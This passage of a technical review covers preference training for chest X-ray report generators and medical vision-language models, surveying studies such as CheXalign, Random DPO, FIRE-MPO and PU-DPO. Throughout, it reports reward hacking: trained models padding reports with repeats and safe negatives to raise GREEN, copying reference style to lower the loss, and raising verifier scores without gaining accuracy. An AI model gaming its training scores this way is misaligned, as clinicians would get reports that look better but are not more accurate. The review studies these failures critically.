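Two further details suggest that training changed what the model writes more than what it gets from the film. Hein and colleagues froze the image encoder and trained only the language model. They also tested the trained models on six other chest X-ray tasks, including identifying diseases and answering questions. Average accuracy stayed at 82.2% for CheXagent-2 with either judge, and within a percentage point of the original 76.0% for every version of CheXagent. They present this as a good result because the models forgot nothing, but it also means that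 better reports didn't come with better answers about what a film shows.

The only expert check was by one radiologist, who marked up 18 reports on three selected cases with access to the films and reference reports. In one case, the model reported a pair of effusions that it had missed before training. However, the trained model also called the heart "enlarged but stable" without having seen an earlier film. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the study is incomplete without a larger evaluation by radiologists.

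### How the reports grew to two and a half times their length

Hein and colleagues at first chose each objective's settings, such as $\beta$, to maximize the GREEN score on held-out films. With these settings, DPO lengthened the average CheXagent report from 55.8 words to 140.2, while the radiologists' reports averaged 58.4. Most of the extra text repeated things the report had already said.

GREEN's formula allows this because it has no length penalty. The invented report with two matched findings and two significant errors scores 0.5. If the report repeats "the lungs are clear" and the judge counts a third match, the score rises to 3/(3+2) = 0.6. Adding safe negatives, such as "no pneumothorax" on films where that is almost always true, also raises the score.

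The preferred reports in the training pairs were on average only 3.6 words longer than the rejected ones, yet training lengthened the model's reports by 84 words. Hein and colleagues cite earlier work showing that DPO amplifies small length biases. The pairs were only part of the cause, since pairs ranked by BERTScore had nearly the same bias and there was no clear trade-off between length and BERTScore. Choosing the settings by GREEN also contributed, because it favoured the training runs with the longest reports.

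The remedy was a length-controlled score:

$$\text{LC-GREEN} = \frac{\text{GREEN}}{\max(\text{words in report}/\text{words in reference},\ 1)}$$

A report that scores 0.6 on GREEN but is twice as long as the reference gets 0.3. A report shorter than the reference keeps its GREEN score, so the formula does not penalize reports for saying too little.

| Objective (CheXagent) | Average length, settings chosen by GREEN | Average length, settings chosen by LC-GREEN |
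|---|---|---|
| DPO | 140.2 | 68.7 |
| Length-controlled DPO | 111.5 | 53.5 |
| IPO | 100.2 | 58.0 |
| KTO | 71.3 | 55.9 |
| ORPO | 63.1 | 63.1 |

Hein and colleagues used LC-GREEN only to choose settings, because ranking the samples again and retraining would have taken too much computing time. The pairs therefore kept their bias, and some of it carried over into the trained models. On X-rays from CheXpert Plus, which was not used in training, DPO with GREEN as judge raised the GREEN score by 30% but LC-GREEN by only 10%. KTO raised GREEN by 37% and LC-GREEN by 31%.

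CheXagent-2 is a less clear case. Its reports grew from 46.8 to 60.9 words, but they were originally shorter than the radiologists' reports, so part of the growth may have been a correction.

### Repeating the cycle

After one round of training, the model writes higher-scoring reports, which could supply better pairs for another round. *Online Iterative Self-Alignment for Radiology Report Generation* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes three such rounds on a small report generator with about 230 million parameters. The training used three scores at once: GREEN, the overlap between RadGraph networks, and RadCliQ, a composite of other text metrics. The model takes an extra input, a set of weights that determines how much each score counts.

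Their pairing rule differs from that of *CheXalign* because the small model writes nearly the same report every time for a given film. They grouped the generated reports by CheXbert label. In each group, they used the best-scoring reports as the preferred outputs for their films and paired each with a rejected report, chosen at random from a different film in the same group. The rejected report describes another patient with the same labelled conditions. Each round used 10,000 pairs per score.

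All three scores improved in every round: GREEN and the RadGraph overlap rose, while RadCliQ, for which lower is better, fell. Much less happened to CheXbert F1, at least when all the weight was on GREEN:

| All weight on GREEN | GREEN, MIMIC-CXR | CheXbert F1, MIMIC-CXR | GREEN, IU X-Ray | CheXbert F1, IU X-Ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.289 | 0.476 | 0.457 | 0.211 |
| Round 1 | 0.326 | 0.484 | 0.482 | 0.212 |
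| Round 2 | 0.337 | 0.486 | 0.513 | 0.214 |
| Round 3 | 0.341 | 0.484 | 0.527 | 0.216 |

Over three rounds of training, the GREEN score rose by 18% on MIMIC-CXR and 15% on IU X-Ray, a separate collection from Indiana University, while CheXbert F1 rose by about 2% on each. GREEN may have risen more because it also counts errors of location and severity, which CheXbert's 14 labels don't cover. But the model could equally have learned to raise its GREEN score without a matching gain in accuracy.

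CheXbert F1 on MIMIC-CXR improved from 0.476 to 0.516 with all the weight on RadGraph. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to similarities in how the two measures are calculated, which makes the gain weaker evidence of better diagnoses. CheXbert also isn't fully independent of the training, because its labels were used to determine which reports could form a pair. The other main measures are the training scores themselves. Xiao and colleagues did not have radiologists read the reports, and they acknowledge that existing metrics may not match what clinicians need.

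Under simplifying assumptions, they also derive a limit on how far the trained model can fall short of the best possible one. The limit tightens when the training pairs cover the kinds of report that the best model would write. But "best" is defined by the preferences in those pairs, which come from the three scores. If GREEN scores a type of report wrongly, more rounds of training will bring the model closer to that error.

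### How much the ranking itself adds

A model's scores could rise after preference training even if the verifier ranked the outputs poorly. Any further training on chest X-ray reports might help, and so might training on any contrast between two reports.

Samokhin, Shirokikh and colleagues (2025), in *Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation*, did not use a verifier. For each X-ray, the preferred output is the radiologist's report, and the rejected output is the report for another X-ray, chosen at random. They applied this method to publicly available report generators from three sources, including MAIRA-2.

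The rule has a useful property that follows from the DPO loss. Each report is as likely to appear as the rejected output for some other film as it is to appear as the preferred output for its own. Suppose that training changes the model's probabilities in a way that ignores the input, for example by making every long report more likely. Averaged over the data, the changes for preferred and rejected reports are then equal, so

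$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_w - \Delta_l] = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma(\beta(\Delta_w-\Delta_l))\big] \ge \log 2$$

The inequality holds because $-\log\sigma$ is convex, and log 2 is the loss before training starts. The model can therefore lower its average loss only by using the film or any clinical text that comes with it. In pairs ranked by GREEN, the preferred reports are longer on average, so a model can lower the loss without using the film or text, by writing more about every film. But random reports usually differ in obvious ways, such as whether the patient has a breathing tube, so the model probably learns little from them about subtle signs.

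The gains were modest but consistent on the two main collections. MAIRA-2's score on an inverted RadCliQ, where higher is better, rose from 0.909 to 0.932 on MIMIC-CXR and from 0.674 to 0.707 on CheXpert Plus. MAIRA-2's extra training data included CheXpert Plus, so part of the second gain may reflect training on that hospital's reports. On IU X-Ray, which was not used in this training, the score fell for three of the five models. Training used no verifier, so the test metrics could not depend on one. However, the metrics again compare the output with reference reports, which were also the preferred outputs in training.

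A radiologist with 15 years of experience compared 100 pairs of reports that the model wrote before and after this training. The radiologist preferred the trained model's report in 33 cases and the original's in 7, and rated the other 60 as ties. The margin is clear, but the comparison included only one reader and one model.

One report that Samokhin and colleagues present as an example of greater detail contradicts itself. The radiologist had described massive, unchanged abnormalities in both lungs. The trained model reported a large right pleural effusion, then a "small to moderate right pleural effusion" in the same report, and also a small one on the left. At least one of the two statements about the right effusion must be wrong.

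*Random DPO* tests ranking only indirectly, because its preferred outputs are radiologists' reports and not the model's own samples. It also has no control group that received the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning. *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes this control. It compares each of nine DPO variants with ordinary fine-tuning on the same 10,000 instructions, using two general medical models of about 7 billion parameters.

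Of the nine, only IRPO (iterative reasoning preference optimisation) ranks the model's own samples. It draws 20 answers and pairs the best with the worst according to ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. The other eight build pairs by altering text or images. For the test reports, a language model calculated the share of statements in the reference report that the output confirmed (completeness) and the share it contradicted.

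| Model and training | Questions answered correctly | Report completeness | Report contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med, original | 38.7% | 15.8% | 11.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.0% | 11.0% | 13.6% |
| Ranked samples (IRPO) | 39.0% | 18.3% | 12.0% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision, original | 49.1% | 21.8% | 23.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 51.9% | 21.9% | 22.8% |
| Ranked samples (IRPO) | 52.7% | 22.1% | 21.6% |

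Training on ranked samples gave LLaVA-Med its most complete reports but barely improved its question answering, where ordinary fine-tuning did better. For HuatuoGPT-Vision, training on ranked samples did slightly better than fine-tuning on all three measures. Across all nine variants, many differences were no larger than the variation between runs. Kim, Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit usually credited to DPO may come from the additional training. Their test measures differ from the score used for ranking, so the evaluation isn't circular.

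Their expert review suggests that ranking had few accurate reports to choose from. Two experts found severe misreadings of the image in 33 of 40 X-ray reports by the original LLaVA-Med. When a model severely misreads most X-rays, the best of 20 samples is likely to be wrong too. The experts didn't review IRPO, but they reviewed two variants that train on altered outputs. With these variants, severe misreadings fell from 82.5% of reports to 57.5% and 60%, while minor ones rose from 15% to 35%.

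Vague statements also became more common. The original model's reports contained 9 cases of anatomy described too broadly, such as "right lung" where the reference names the right lower lobe. The two DPO variants had 22 and 14 such cases, and ordinary fine-tuning had 24, so the increase isn't specific to DPO. As a proof of concept, Kim, Lee and colleagues built new pairs aimed at four common kinds of visual error, including this one. Accuracy on the question sets rose to about 45.5%, compared with 42.0% for the best of the nine variants.

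### When a verifier favours saying less

A verifier that checks for false claims can push a model towards empty reports, because vague claims are less likely to be wrong and omitted claims can't be wrong. This is the opposite of the length problem in *CheXalign*.

Noise in the verifier makes this worse. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of true claims and compares two error-free summaries, one with 20 claims and the other with 8. The longer summary receives one false flag on average and the shorter one 0.4. Dividing by the number of claims doesn't solve the problem, because the shorter summary still has a 66% chance of receiving no flags ($0.95^8$), compared with 36% for the longer one ($0.95^{20}$). If the summary that looks cleaner is ranked higher, the shorter one will usually be preferred.

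Reference reports can cause the same bias. In *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues give the example of an intensive-care film taken to check the position of a tube. The radiologist may not mention an enlarged heart. A judge that compares generated reports with this reference then ranks a report that correctly mentions the enlarged heart below one that omits it, and the model learns from the pair to omit it. Their method treats findings missing from the reference as unlabelled, not absent.

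The best test of a remedy used only text, without images. In *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to summarise hospital stays from patients' records. Their verifier retrieves passages from the record for each claim and labels the claim supported, not supported (contradicted by the record) or not addressed.

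Its verdicts on single claims are poor. Even the most confident "not supported" flags were right only about 29% of the time on development data, and they caught only 18% of the contradicted claims. They still carry information, since only 8% of all claims were contradicted, so a flagged claim was 3.6 times as likely as an average one to be wrong. Liu and colleagues therefore compared whole summaries. They sampled eight for each prompt and scored them as follows:

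$$U = n_{\text{supported}} - 3\,n_{\text{not supported}} - 0.5\,n_{\text{not addressed}} + 0.25\min(n, 12) - \text{penalties}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of claims, and the penalties discourage repetition and stock phrases. Two summaries could form a pair only if their scores differed by at least 2 and their claim counts by no more than six. The preferred summary also had to have almost no flags, and the rejected one at least one confident flag. This left 1,513 pairs. The preferred summaries averaged 0.5 flagged claims and the rejected ones 4.8, though both had almost the same total number of claims.

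Liu and colleagues tested which parts mattered by training models on different pairs from the same prompts, with three training runs per version. They also evaluated the results with GPT-4o, which they had not used to build the pairs.

| Training pairs | Contradicted claims, training verifier | Contradicted claims, GPT-4o | Supported claims per summary, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 10.7% | 11.6% | 12.0 |
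| Random pairs in random order | 10.3% | 10.2% | 11.6 |
| Ranked, without coverage controls | 1.6% | 8.6% | 12.4 |
| Ranked, with coverage controls | 1.3% | 7.4% | 13.1 |
| Coverage controls, no flag requirements | 2.0% | 7.1% | 13.9 |

This is the cleanest evidence that a verifier's ranking can help, because the random pairs came from the same model and the same prompts. It also shows the value of the coverage controls. Without them, the preferred summaries averaged 1.6 fewer claims than the rejected ones, although the quality gap measured by the verifier was even wider. The model trained on these pairs repeated itself more and made fewer supported claims. The training verifier measured little harm (1.6% against 1.3%), while GPT-4o measured a larger difference. The experiment removed claim matching and the repetition penalty together, so it can't separate their effects.

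The measured improvement depends heavily on the judge. For the main trained model, the rate of contradicted claims fell from 10.7% to 1.9% as measured by the training verifier, but from 11.6% to 6.4% as measured by GPT-4o, a relative reduction roughly half as large. On 1,000 patients from a later version of the same hospital's records, the rate fell from 1.9% to 0.9% as measured by the training verifier, but only from 11.2% to 10.2% as measured by GPT-4o.

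Two researchers compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which model had written which. In 100 assessments, they judged the trained model's summary more faithful to the record 56 times and the original model's 18 times. They also preferred the trained model for keeping important information, by 47 to 20, which suggests it had not learned to say less. Neither researcher was a practising clinician, and the cases came from only 20 patients.

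Claim matching guards against both failures, whereas LC-GREEN penalises only excess length. Claim matching is harder to apply to X-rays, because the verifier can't search an image the way it searches the text of a hospital record.

### Training on the films being read

In *Phrase-grounded APO for Improving Chest X-ray Report Generation*, Mahmood and Syeda-Mahmood (2026) use a fact-checker to adjust a report generator while it is in use. The fact-checker checks reports against the X-ray image, so it needs no reference report. The method makes a preference pair from one report instead of ranking several samples. The fact-checker looks for errors in the report, a language model corrects them, and the corrected version is treated as preferred and the original as rejected. An earlier system, described by Mahmood, Yan and Syeda-Mahmood in *Automatic Correction of Generative AI Reports using Fact-Checking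 Model-guided LLMs*, corrected reports but did not use the corrections to adjust the generator.

The training loss combines the preference between the two texts with a term for each finding's location on the film. This term measures how much the boxes for matching findings overlap in the two reports, according to Paper Notes' *Phrase-grounded APO for Improving Chest X-ray Report Generation*, an online summary of the paper. The summary describes up to ten passes over the test films, with a new set of corrections after each update.

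Mahmood and Syeda-Mahmood state that report quality improved by 30–40% on average across several generators, though the gain depends on the measure. On one dataset, Paper Notes gives average gains from 13.5% for RadGraph F1 to 78.9% for the most favourable metric. Retraining produced an overall average gain of 40% on that dataset, compared with 26.5% for correcting the text without retraining. Retraining could also add findings that the original report had missed, which correction alone couldn't do. On a wider set of data, the average gain was 22.7%, and it fell to 11.4% without the location term.

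The test compares the new reports with radiologists' reports that the method doesn't use during these updates, so it is more independent than testing a GREEN-trained model with GREEN. But the generator can still learn the fact-checker's errors. If the fact-checker mistakes a skin fold for the edge of a collapsed lung, it will add a pneumothorax to the preferred report, and training will make the generator more likely to repeat the mistake on other films. In a hospital using the method, the model would also change with each batch of patients, so the results of last month's safety test might not apply to this month's model.

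### A logic solver's verdicts as labels

A literature search in December 2026 found no study that trains a radiology model on verdicts from a logic solver. Such verdicts seem well suited to serve as preference labels, since they are consistent and need no reference report, but Singh and colleagues use their solver only to check finished reports. The closest method is the consistency reward in *RadHiera*, which doesn't use a solver.

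The sampling procedure would be easy to apply. A report could earn a point for each diagnosis that follows from its findings and lose one for each unsupported or missed diagnosis. Take the film on which both costophrenic angles are sharp and a small pneumonia hides behind the heart, and suppose that the model writes three reports:

| Sampled report | Solver's verdict | Score | What is true |
|---|---|---|---|
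| Right angle blunted. Pleural effusion. | Effusion supported | +1 | Both statements are false |
| Angles sharp. Lungs clear. | Nothing claimed or missed | 0 | It describes the film correctly |
| Angles sharp. Lungs clear. Pneumonia. | Pneumonia unsupported | −1 | The diagnosis is a lucky guess |

The procedure would prefer the report with the invented effusion and reject the lucky guess. Rejecting the guess is right, but training would also make the model more likely to invent a sign that justifies a diagnosis. Scoring only the errors would leave the first two reports tied, so the false one could still become the preferred output. Both labeling and evaluation would need a separate check of the findings against the film. Otherwise, a model that had learned to invent blunted angles would appear to have improved.

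## Training on edited reports and altered images

Two reports sampled from one model usually differ in length and wording as well as in their findings, and DPO can reward any of these differences. That is partly why Hein and colleagues ended up with reports two and a half times as long. The alternative is to make the pair by editing one report. In the report with the invented blunted angle, changing "blunted" to "sharp" and deleting the effusion produces a second report that differs from the first only in the clinical error.

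Part of the benefit follows from the DPO loss. A report's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Both reports contain the same tokens up to the first edit, so those terms cancel in the loss. After the edit, even matching words follow different text, so their terms cancel only partly.

### Removing mentions of scans the model never saw

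Radiologists' reports often compare a film with an earlier one. In *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022) traced a common model error, referring to earlier scans that don't exist, to training on such reports. A model that received one film has no evidence that "the opacity has increased," even if the statement is true of the patient.

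Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, trained a model to avoid hallucinated references to earlier scans. They believe this was the first use of DPO on a medical VLM. They took 19,806 MIMIC-CXR reports selected for containing the letters "compar" and had GPT-4 edit each one line by line. GPT-4 rewrote lines that partly depended on an earlier scan ("Consolidation has worsened" became "Consolidation is present") and deleted lines that meant little without one, such as "Cardiac size is unchanged". The edited report was then used as the preferred output and the radiologist's original as the rejected one. In some runs, they also halved the weight of unedited lines in the loss or set it to zero.

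Banerjee and colleagues report that training on edited reports cut the number of lines mentioning nonexistent scans by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8, while scores for clinical accuracy held steady. This worked even though GPT-4 had removed only about 60% of these references from the training reports. But this error is easy to train away, because the researchers could count it with a list of key terms, and a model can learn to avoid those terms without using the film. An invented effusion is harder to train away because the same sentence can be correct for one film and wrong for another.

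### One score for the whole response

Suppose two answers differ only in whether they place an opacity in the left or the right lung. The DPO loss falls whenever the preferred answer's total log-probability rises relative to the other's. That rise can come from the word "left" or from a stock phrase such as "the image shows".

Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, measured where the rise occurs. They compared models trained with DPO, with MMedPO, which weights whole preference pairs by clinical importance, and with their own method, FIRE-MPO. Each model assigned probabilities to the words in the same radiologists' reports from IU X-Ray. For each report, the researchers recorded which model had raised the probability of the medical words (findings, locations and measurements) the most, and did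 the same for the other words.

| Training | Largest rise on medical words | Largest rise on other words |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.0% of reports | 36.2% |
| MMedPO | 27.0% | 33.4% |
| FIRE-MPO | 59.0% | 30.4% |

By chance, each of the three models would rank first in about 33% of reports. DPO ranked first for medical words in far fewer. These percentages count reports and don't measure the size of the reward, so they show that DPO raised the reward for medical words less than the other two models did, but it may still have raised it. FIRE-MPO's lead is expected because its loss targets these words directly.

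### Learning the style of the reference

An easy way to build preference pairs is to label the reference answer as preferred and the model's own answer as rejected. References tend to be short and structured, while the model's answers are long and explanatory, so a model can lower the loss by writing shorter answers to everything. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues call this stylistic reward hacking. Their model, trained on such pairs, copied the length of the references and got better at ranking preferred answers above rejected ones, but its medical accuracy did not improve.

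They then compared three ways of writing the pairs, with the same loss throughout:

| Preferred and rejected answers | Accuracy on SLAKE | Accuracy on VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|
| Style not controlled | 56.6% | 57.4% |
| Both in the reference's style | 62.1% | 61.2% |
| Both in the model's own style | 63.6% | 58.1% |

Matching the two styles helped on both question sets, but neither style was better on both. *Random Direct Preference Optimization* avoids the mismatch by pairing each radiologist's report with another radiologist's report.

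### How FIRE-MPO works

FIRE-MPO starts from an answer or report that the model wrote. If the text contains an error, a language model replaces only the wrong statements with facts from the reference, and the corrected version becomes the preferred output. If the text is correct, the language model inserts a plausible error to create the rejected output. In reports, the language model may change at most two or three words per sentence.

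The method also makes a damaged copy of the image. A language model names the region that the question concerns, a segmentation model outlines it, and software adds random noise inside the outline. On this copy the preference is reversed, to penalise a correct answer given without its evidence. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m(v)) + \gamma\log\sigma(-m(v'))\big] + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

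$$m(v) = \beta\sum_{i}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^+\mid v,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^+\mid v,q)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^-\mid v,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^-\mid v,q)}\right]$$

Here $v$ is the image, $v'$ the damaged copy and $q$ the question. The sum runs only over the edited words, $y_i^+$ in the preferred output and $y_i^-$ in the rejected one. The weights are $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$.

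So few words carry the reward that training can easily damage the rest of the model's behaviour. The regulariser $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$ limits this by penalising divergence from the frozen copy in both directions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_t\big[\lambda\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) + (1-\lambda)\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big], \qquad \lambda = 0.5$$

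The first term penalises the model for abandoning words that the frozen copy considers likely. The second penalises it for adopting words that the copy considers unlikely. (The paper prints this formula with a minus sign, which would reward drift, but its pseudocode adds the penalty as shown here.)

The researchers trained two models and averaged their scores over SLAKE, VQA-RAD and report writing on IU X-Ray, using GREEN to score the reports. RRPO, an earlier method, also rewards only the words that differ, but its loss doesn't use damaged images.

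| Training | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2 | 63.2 |
| DPO | 64.5 | 62.7 |
| RRPO | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| FIRE-MPO | 69.7 | 67.4 |

On reports alone, FIRE-MPO raised HuatuoGPT-Vision's GREEN score from 71.6 to 80.7, while DPO raised it only to 71.7. The evaluation was entirely automatic, and GPT-4o-mini both helped build the training pairs and judged the answers to questions.

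In further experiments with HuatuoGPT-Vision, DPO with reference-style pairs scored 62.0 on SLAKE. Edited pairs alone raised this to 64.3, the new loss alone to 63.8, and both together to 68.1. Without the regulariser, the GREEN score fell to 58.4, well below the untrained model's. The paper attributes this drop to removing the first KL term, but the score was 81.0 with only the second term, so a penalty in either direction prevents the drop.

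The damaged images added little. Leaving them out lowered the overall average from 69.7 to 69.3 and raised the GREEN score from 80.7 to 81.8. But damaging the whole image by blacking it out lowered the average to 60.7.

### Real films instead of noise

One of the paper's prompts gives the question "is there a pneumothorax?" with the answer "no", and names the lungs as the region to outline. The noise then covers the lungs, and the reversed preference trains the model to favour the claim that there is a pneumothorax. A radiologist would say that the film can't be assessed, but the pair doesn't include that answer.

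Noise also looks nothing like healthy lung, so a model could learn to reverse its answer whenever it detects a grainy patch. The newest models pass blank-image tests in a similar way, by detecting that the image is empty.

*Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by using real films. Its method, DPO-Clin, searches the training set for films whose radiologist's report matches the model's wrong report on every extracted finding, then picks the one that looks most like the original film. If the model wrongly reported an effusion on film A, film B might be a similar film from a patient who has one. The model is then trained to prefer the corrected report on A and its own original report on B, so each report is right for one of the films.

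The loss is $-\log\sigma(d_A) - \log\sigma(-d_B)$, where $d$ is DPO's scaled gap between the corrected report and the model's original. A model that ignores the film has $d_A = d_B$, so, as with randomly paired reports, it can't reduce the loss below its starting value, here $2\log 2$. FIRE-MPO's image term is much easier to satisfy because its weight is only 0.1. If the wording alone reveals the right answer, a model that ignores the image can reduce FIRE-MPO's ranking loss from 0.76 to 0.34. This may be one reason the damaged images contributed so little.

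Switching films did help DPO-Clin. For the report generator R2GenGPT, CheXbert F1 averaged over the 14 labels rose from 0.389 to 0.420 with the edited texts alone and to 0.437 when film switching was added, so the edited texts accounted for about two-thirds of the gain. As in Lotfinia and colleagues' swap tests, the two films differ in more than the finding, and a model could also use those other differences.

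Neither paper tests its trained models on images with the lesion erased. Both instead present attention maps, which are weak evidence of better grounding. Even a good result on an erasure test would not be conclusive, since MedScope-4B did well on one but was still inaccurate on new films.

### Finding the errors to correct

DPO-Clin uses a separate program, rather than GPT-4o, to find the errors in the vision-language model's report. The program extracts the findings from this report and the radiologist's, notes whether each is present or absent, and matches them up. It then lists which findings the model got right, invented, missed, or wrongly marked as present or absent. GPT-4o uses this list to correct the report while keeping the model's phrasing.

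In an experiment with RADAR, another report generator, training on GPT-4o's corrections helped only with the list. CheXbert F1, pooled over all mentions, fell from 0.627 to 0.615 without the list and rose to 0.645 with it. The complete method reached 0.654. Replacing the corrected reports with the radiologists' own gave 0.642 and slightly higher word overlap with the references. This is a milder form of the same style effect, since the result was still better than with no preference training.

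DPO-Clin also trains on findings that the model got right but was unsure of. It creates the rejected report by replacing the correct finding with the model's second choice. The average uncertainty of correct findings fell from 0.514 to 0.282, but Hu and colleagues don't report this figure for wrong findings. If the model became equally sure of those, its confidence would be no more useful to a radiologist than before.

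*CheXPO* focuses mostly on choosing training cases for questions about chest X-rays. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) first ran a fine-tuned model on a small sample of its training questions and collected its failures. They then searched for similar questions, expecting the model to fail those too. It failed about 55% of them, compared with 25% of questions drawn without this search. The preferred output was the reference answer with an explanation that GPT-4o had written from the radiologist's report.

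Of the 30,000 rejected outputs, 25,000 were the model's own wrong answers. The other 5,000 were constructed for questions that the model had answered correctly but with an average token probability below about 0.74. The method changed the anatomy, abnormality or severity in the answer, then retrieved the existing explanation closest to the altered text. The retrieved explanation can differ from the preferred one in more than one fact.

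| Method | How the two outputs differ | Human work it reuses | What improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXPO | Wrong answer and explanation against the reference | Reference answers, radiologists' reports | Short-answer accuracy, 73.2% to 79.7% |
| FIRE-MPO | A few edited words | Reference answers and reports | Average score, by 8.5 and 4.2 points |
| DPO-Clin | Findings that disagree with the reference | Radiologists' reports | Pooled CheXbert F1, 0.627 to 0.654 for RADAR |

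The gains aren't comparable because the models and tests differ. Liang and colleagues scored only the short answer at the start of each response, using exact text match. They observed that before preference training, their model sometimes reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, and this score can't show whether the training changed that.

### When the reference report is silent

Editing a report to match its reference also copies the reference's omissions. DPO-Clin, for example, treats a finding as invented if the radiologist didn't mention it. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* proposes a correction called PU-DPO.

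An editing model first corrects a sampled report to match the reference report, then writes one version that mentions a chosen finding, such as a small left effusion, and one that omits it. If the reference reports the finding, training should favor the version that mentions it. If the reference doesn't mention the finding, ordinary DPO favors the version that omits it, whether or not the finding is present.

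The correction works on averages, because nobody knows which silent reports are wrong. Let $\alpha$ be the share of all films that have the finding. Let $R_p^+$ be the average loss on those films when the target is to mention it, and $R_p^-$ their average loss when the target is to omit it. $R_n^-$ and $R_X^-$ are the average losses for omission on films without the finding and on all films. The loss with perfect labels would be

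$$R = \alpha R_p^+ + (1-\alpha)R_n^-$$

$R_n^-$ can't be measured directly. But the average over all films is a mixture, $R_X^- = \alpha R_p^- + (1-\alpha)R_n^-$, so substitution gives

$$R = \alpha R_p^+ + R_X^- - \alpha R_p^-$$

Every term can now be estimated from films with a reported finding, from the full collection and from $\alpha$.

In the paper's example, a batch of 64 films includes 32 with a reported effusion, an average of 6.4 with an unreported one, and the rest with none. On films with an effusion, the model already favours mentioning it with probability 0.9. Each correctly labelled film then pushes the model towards mentioning effusions with a force of 0.1, and each wrongly labelled one pushes it towards omission with a force of 0.9. In ordinary DPO, the films with an effusion exert a total force of 3.2 towards mentioning and 5.8 towards omission, so the model learns to omit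 effusions even though radiologists reported five out of six of them. The corrected loss gives a net force of 3.84 towards mentioning, the same as perfect labels would give.

To test this, Kobayashi and colleagues deleted known findings from training reports. When they deleted 30% of cardiomegaly mentions, sensitivity (the share of true cases that the model reports) fell from 77% to 68% with ordinary DPO, but only from 80% to 78% with PU-DPO. They gave PU-DPO the true value of $\alpha$, which is unknown in practice. In a test on effusions, PU-DPO did no better than ordinary DPO when they set $\alpha$ to 0.4 instead of 0.5.

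On real MIMIC-CXR reports, they measured sensitivity and specificity (how often the model doesn't report a finding when the patient doesn't have it) for effusion, atelectasis and cardiomegaly. They counted only findings the radiologist explicitly called present or absent.

| Training | MedGemma, sensitivity / specificity | LLaVA-Rad, sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% / 87.8% | 67.8% / 93.5% |
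| Imitating radiologists' reports | 62.8% / 94.2% | 64.8% / 94.4% |
| DPO on edited pairs | 86.1% / 85.7% | 77.2% / 91.3% |
| PU-DPO | 87.4% / 85.8% | 82.5% / 88.8% |

Imitation made MedGemma miss far more findings, as expected if models inherit omissions. Most of the improvement came from the edited pairs, and the correction added a few points of sensitivity. However, LLaVA-Rad's false alarms also rose from 6.5% to 11.2% of the cases without a finding, so a model that misses fewer findings can make more unsupported claims.

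The correction assumes that radiologists omit a finding at random, regardless of how it looks on the film. On 500 films labelled by five radiologists, this assumption failed for cardiomegaly, where the reported and unreported cases looked measurably different. PU-DPO recovered no more of the omitted cardiomegaly cases than ordinary DPO did. Cardiomegaly was also the most often omitted of the three findings, missing from the original reports in 102 of 151 cases. The correction helped with atelectasis, but Kobayashi and colleagues caution that the sample is too small to establish a consistent improvement.

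### Errors from the editor

A board-certified radiologist audited 70 of the PU-DPO pairs, half about effusion and half about cardiomegaly, with access to the film and the original report. Of the 69 pairs rated, the editor had changed the target finding correctly in 68 and left the other findings unchanged in 67.

The preferred reports were less reliable. The radiologist judged 62 of the 70 clinically correct, but only 14 of the 20 in which the original report had stated the finding. According to the radiologist's notes, these preferred reports carried over overstated certainty from the originals, whose writers may also have seen a side view of the chest. An accurate editor can pass on a conclusion that the single frontal film doesn't support, and training then rewards it. The audit also can't measure omissions, because the radiologist was told not to penalise any already in the original report.

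The editing instructions can also produce inconsistent reports, because they require the editor to leave every sentence that doesn't mention the target finding unchanged. If the editor adds an effusion to a report that says "the costophrenic angles are sharp", the report contradicts itself. If it removes an effusion, the report may still describe a blunted angle without its usual cause. Both edits would pass the audit because the rest of the report is intact. A logic check like the one Singh and colleagues built could catch many such pairs before training.

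## When the verifier's score rises and accuracy does not

### How much a noisy label can teach

An automatic verifier can mislabel far more preference pairs than the PU-DPO editor did. When Jin and colleagues had models check their own answers, the models accepted 84% of their right answers and 73% of their wrong ones. These figures are averages over five question sets, calculated from the published rates; the paper's own overall average for wrong answers is slightly lower, at 71%.

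Suppose that a model writes one right and one wrong answer to the same question, and the verifier judges each independently. The verdicts produce a preference pair only if they differ:

| Verdicts | Probability | Resulting label |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer accepted, wrong one rejected | 0.84 × 0.27 = 0.227 | Correct |
| Right answer rejected, wrong one accepted | 0.16 × 0.73 = 0.117 | Backwards |
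| Same verdict for both | 0.656 | None |

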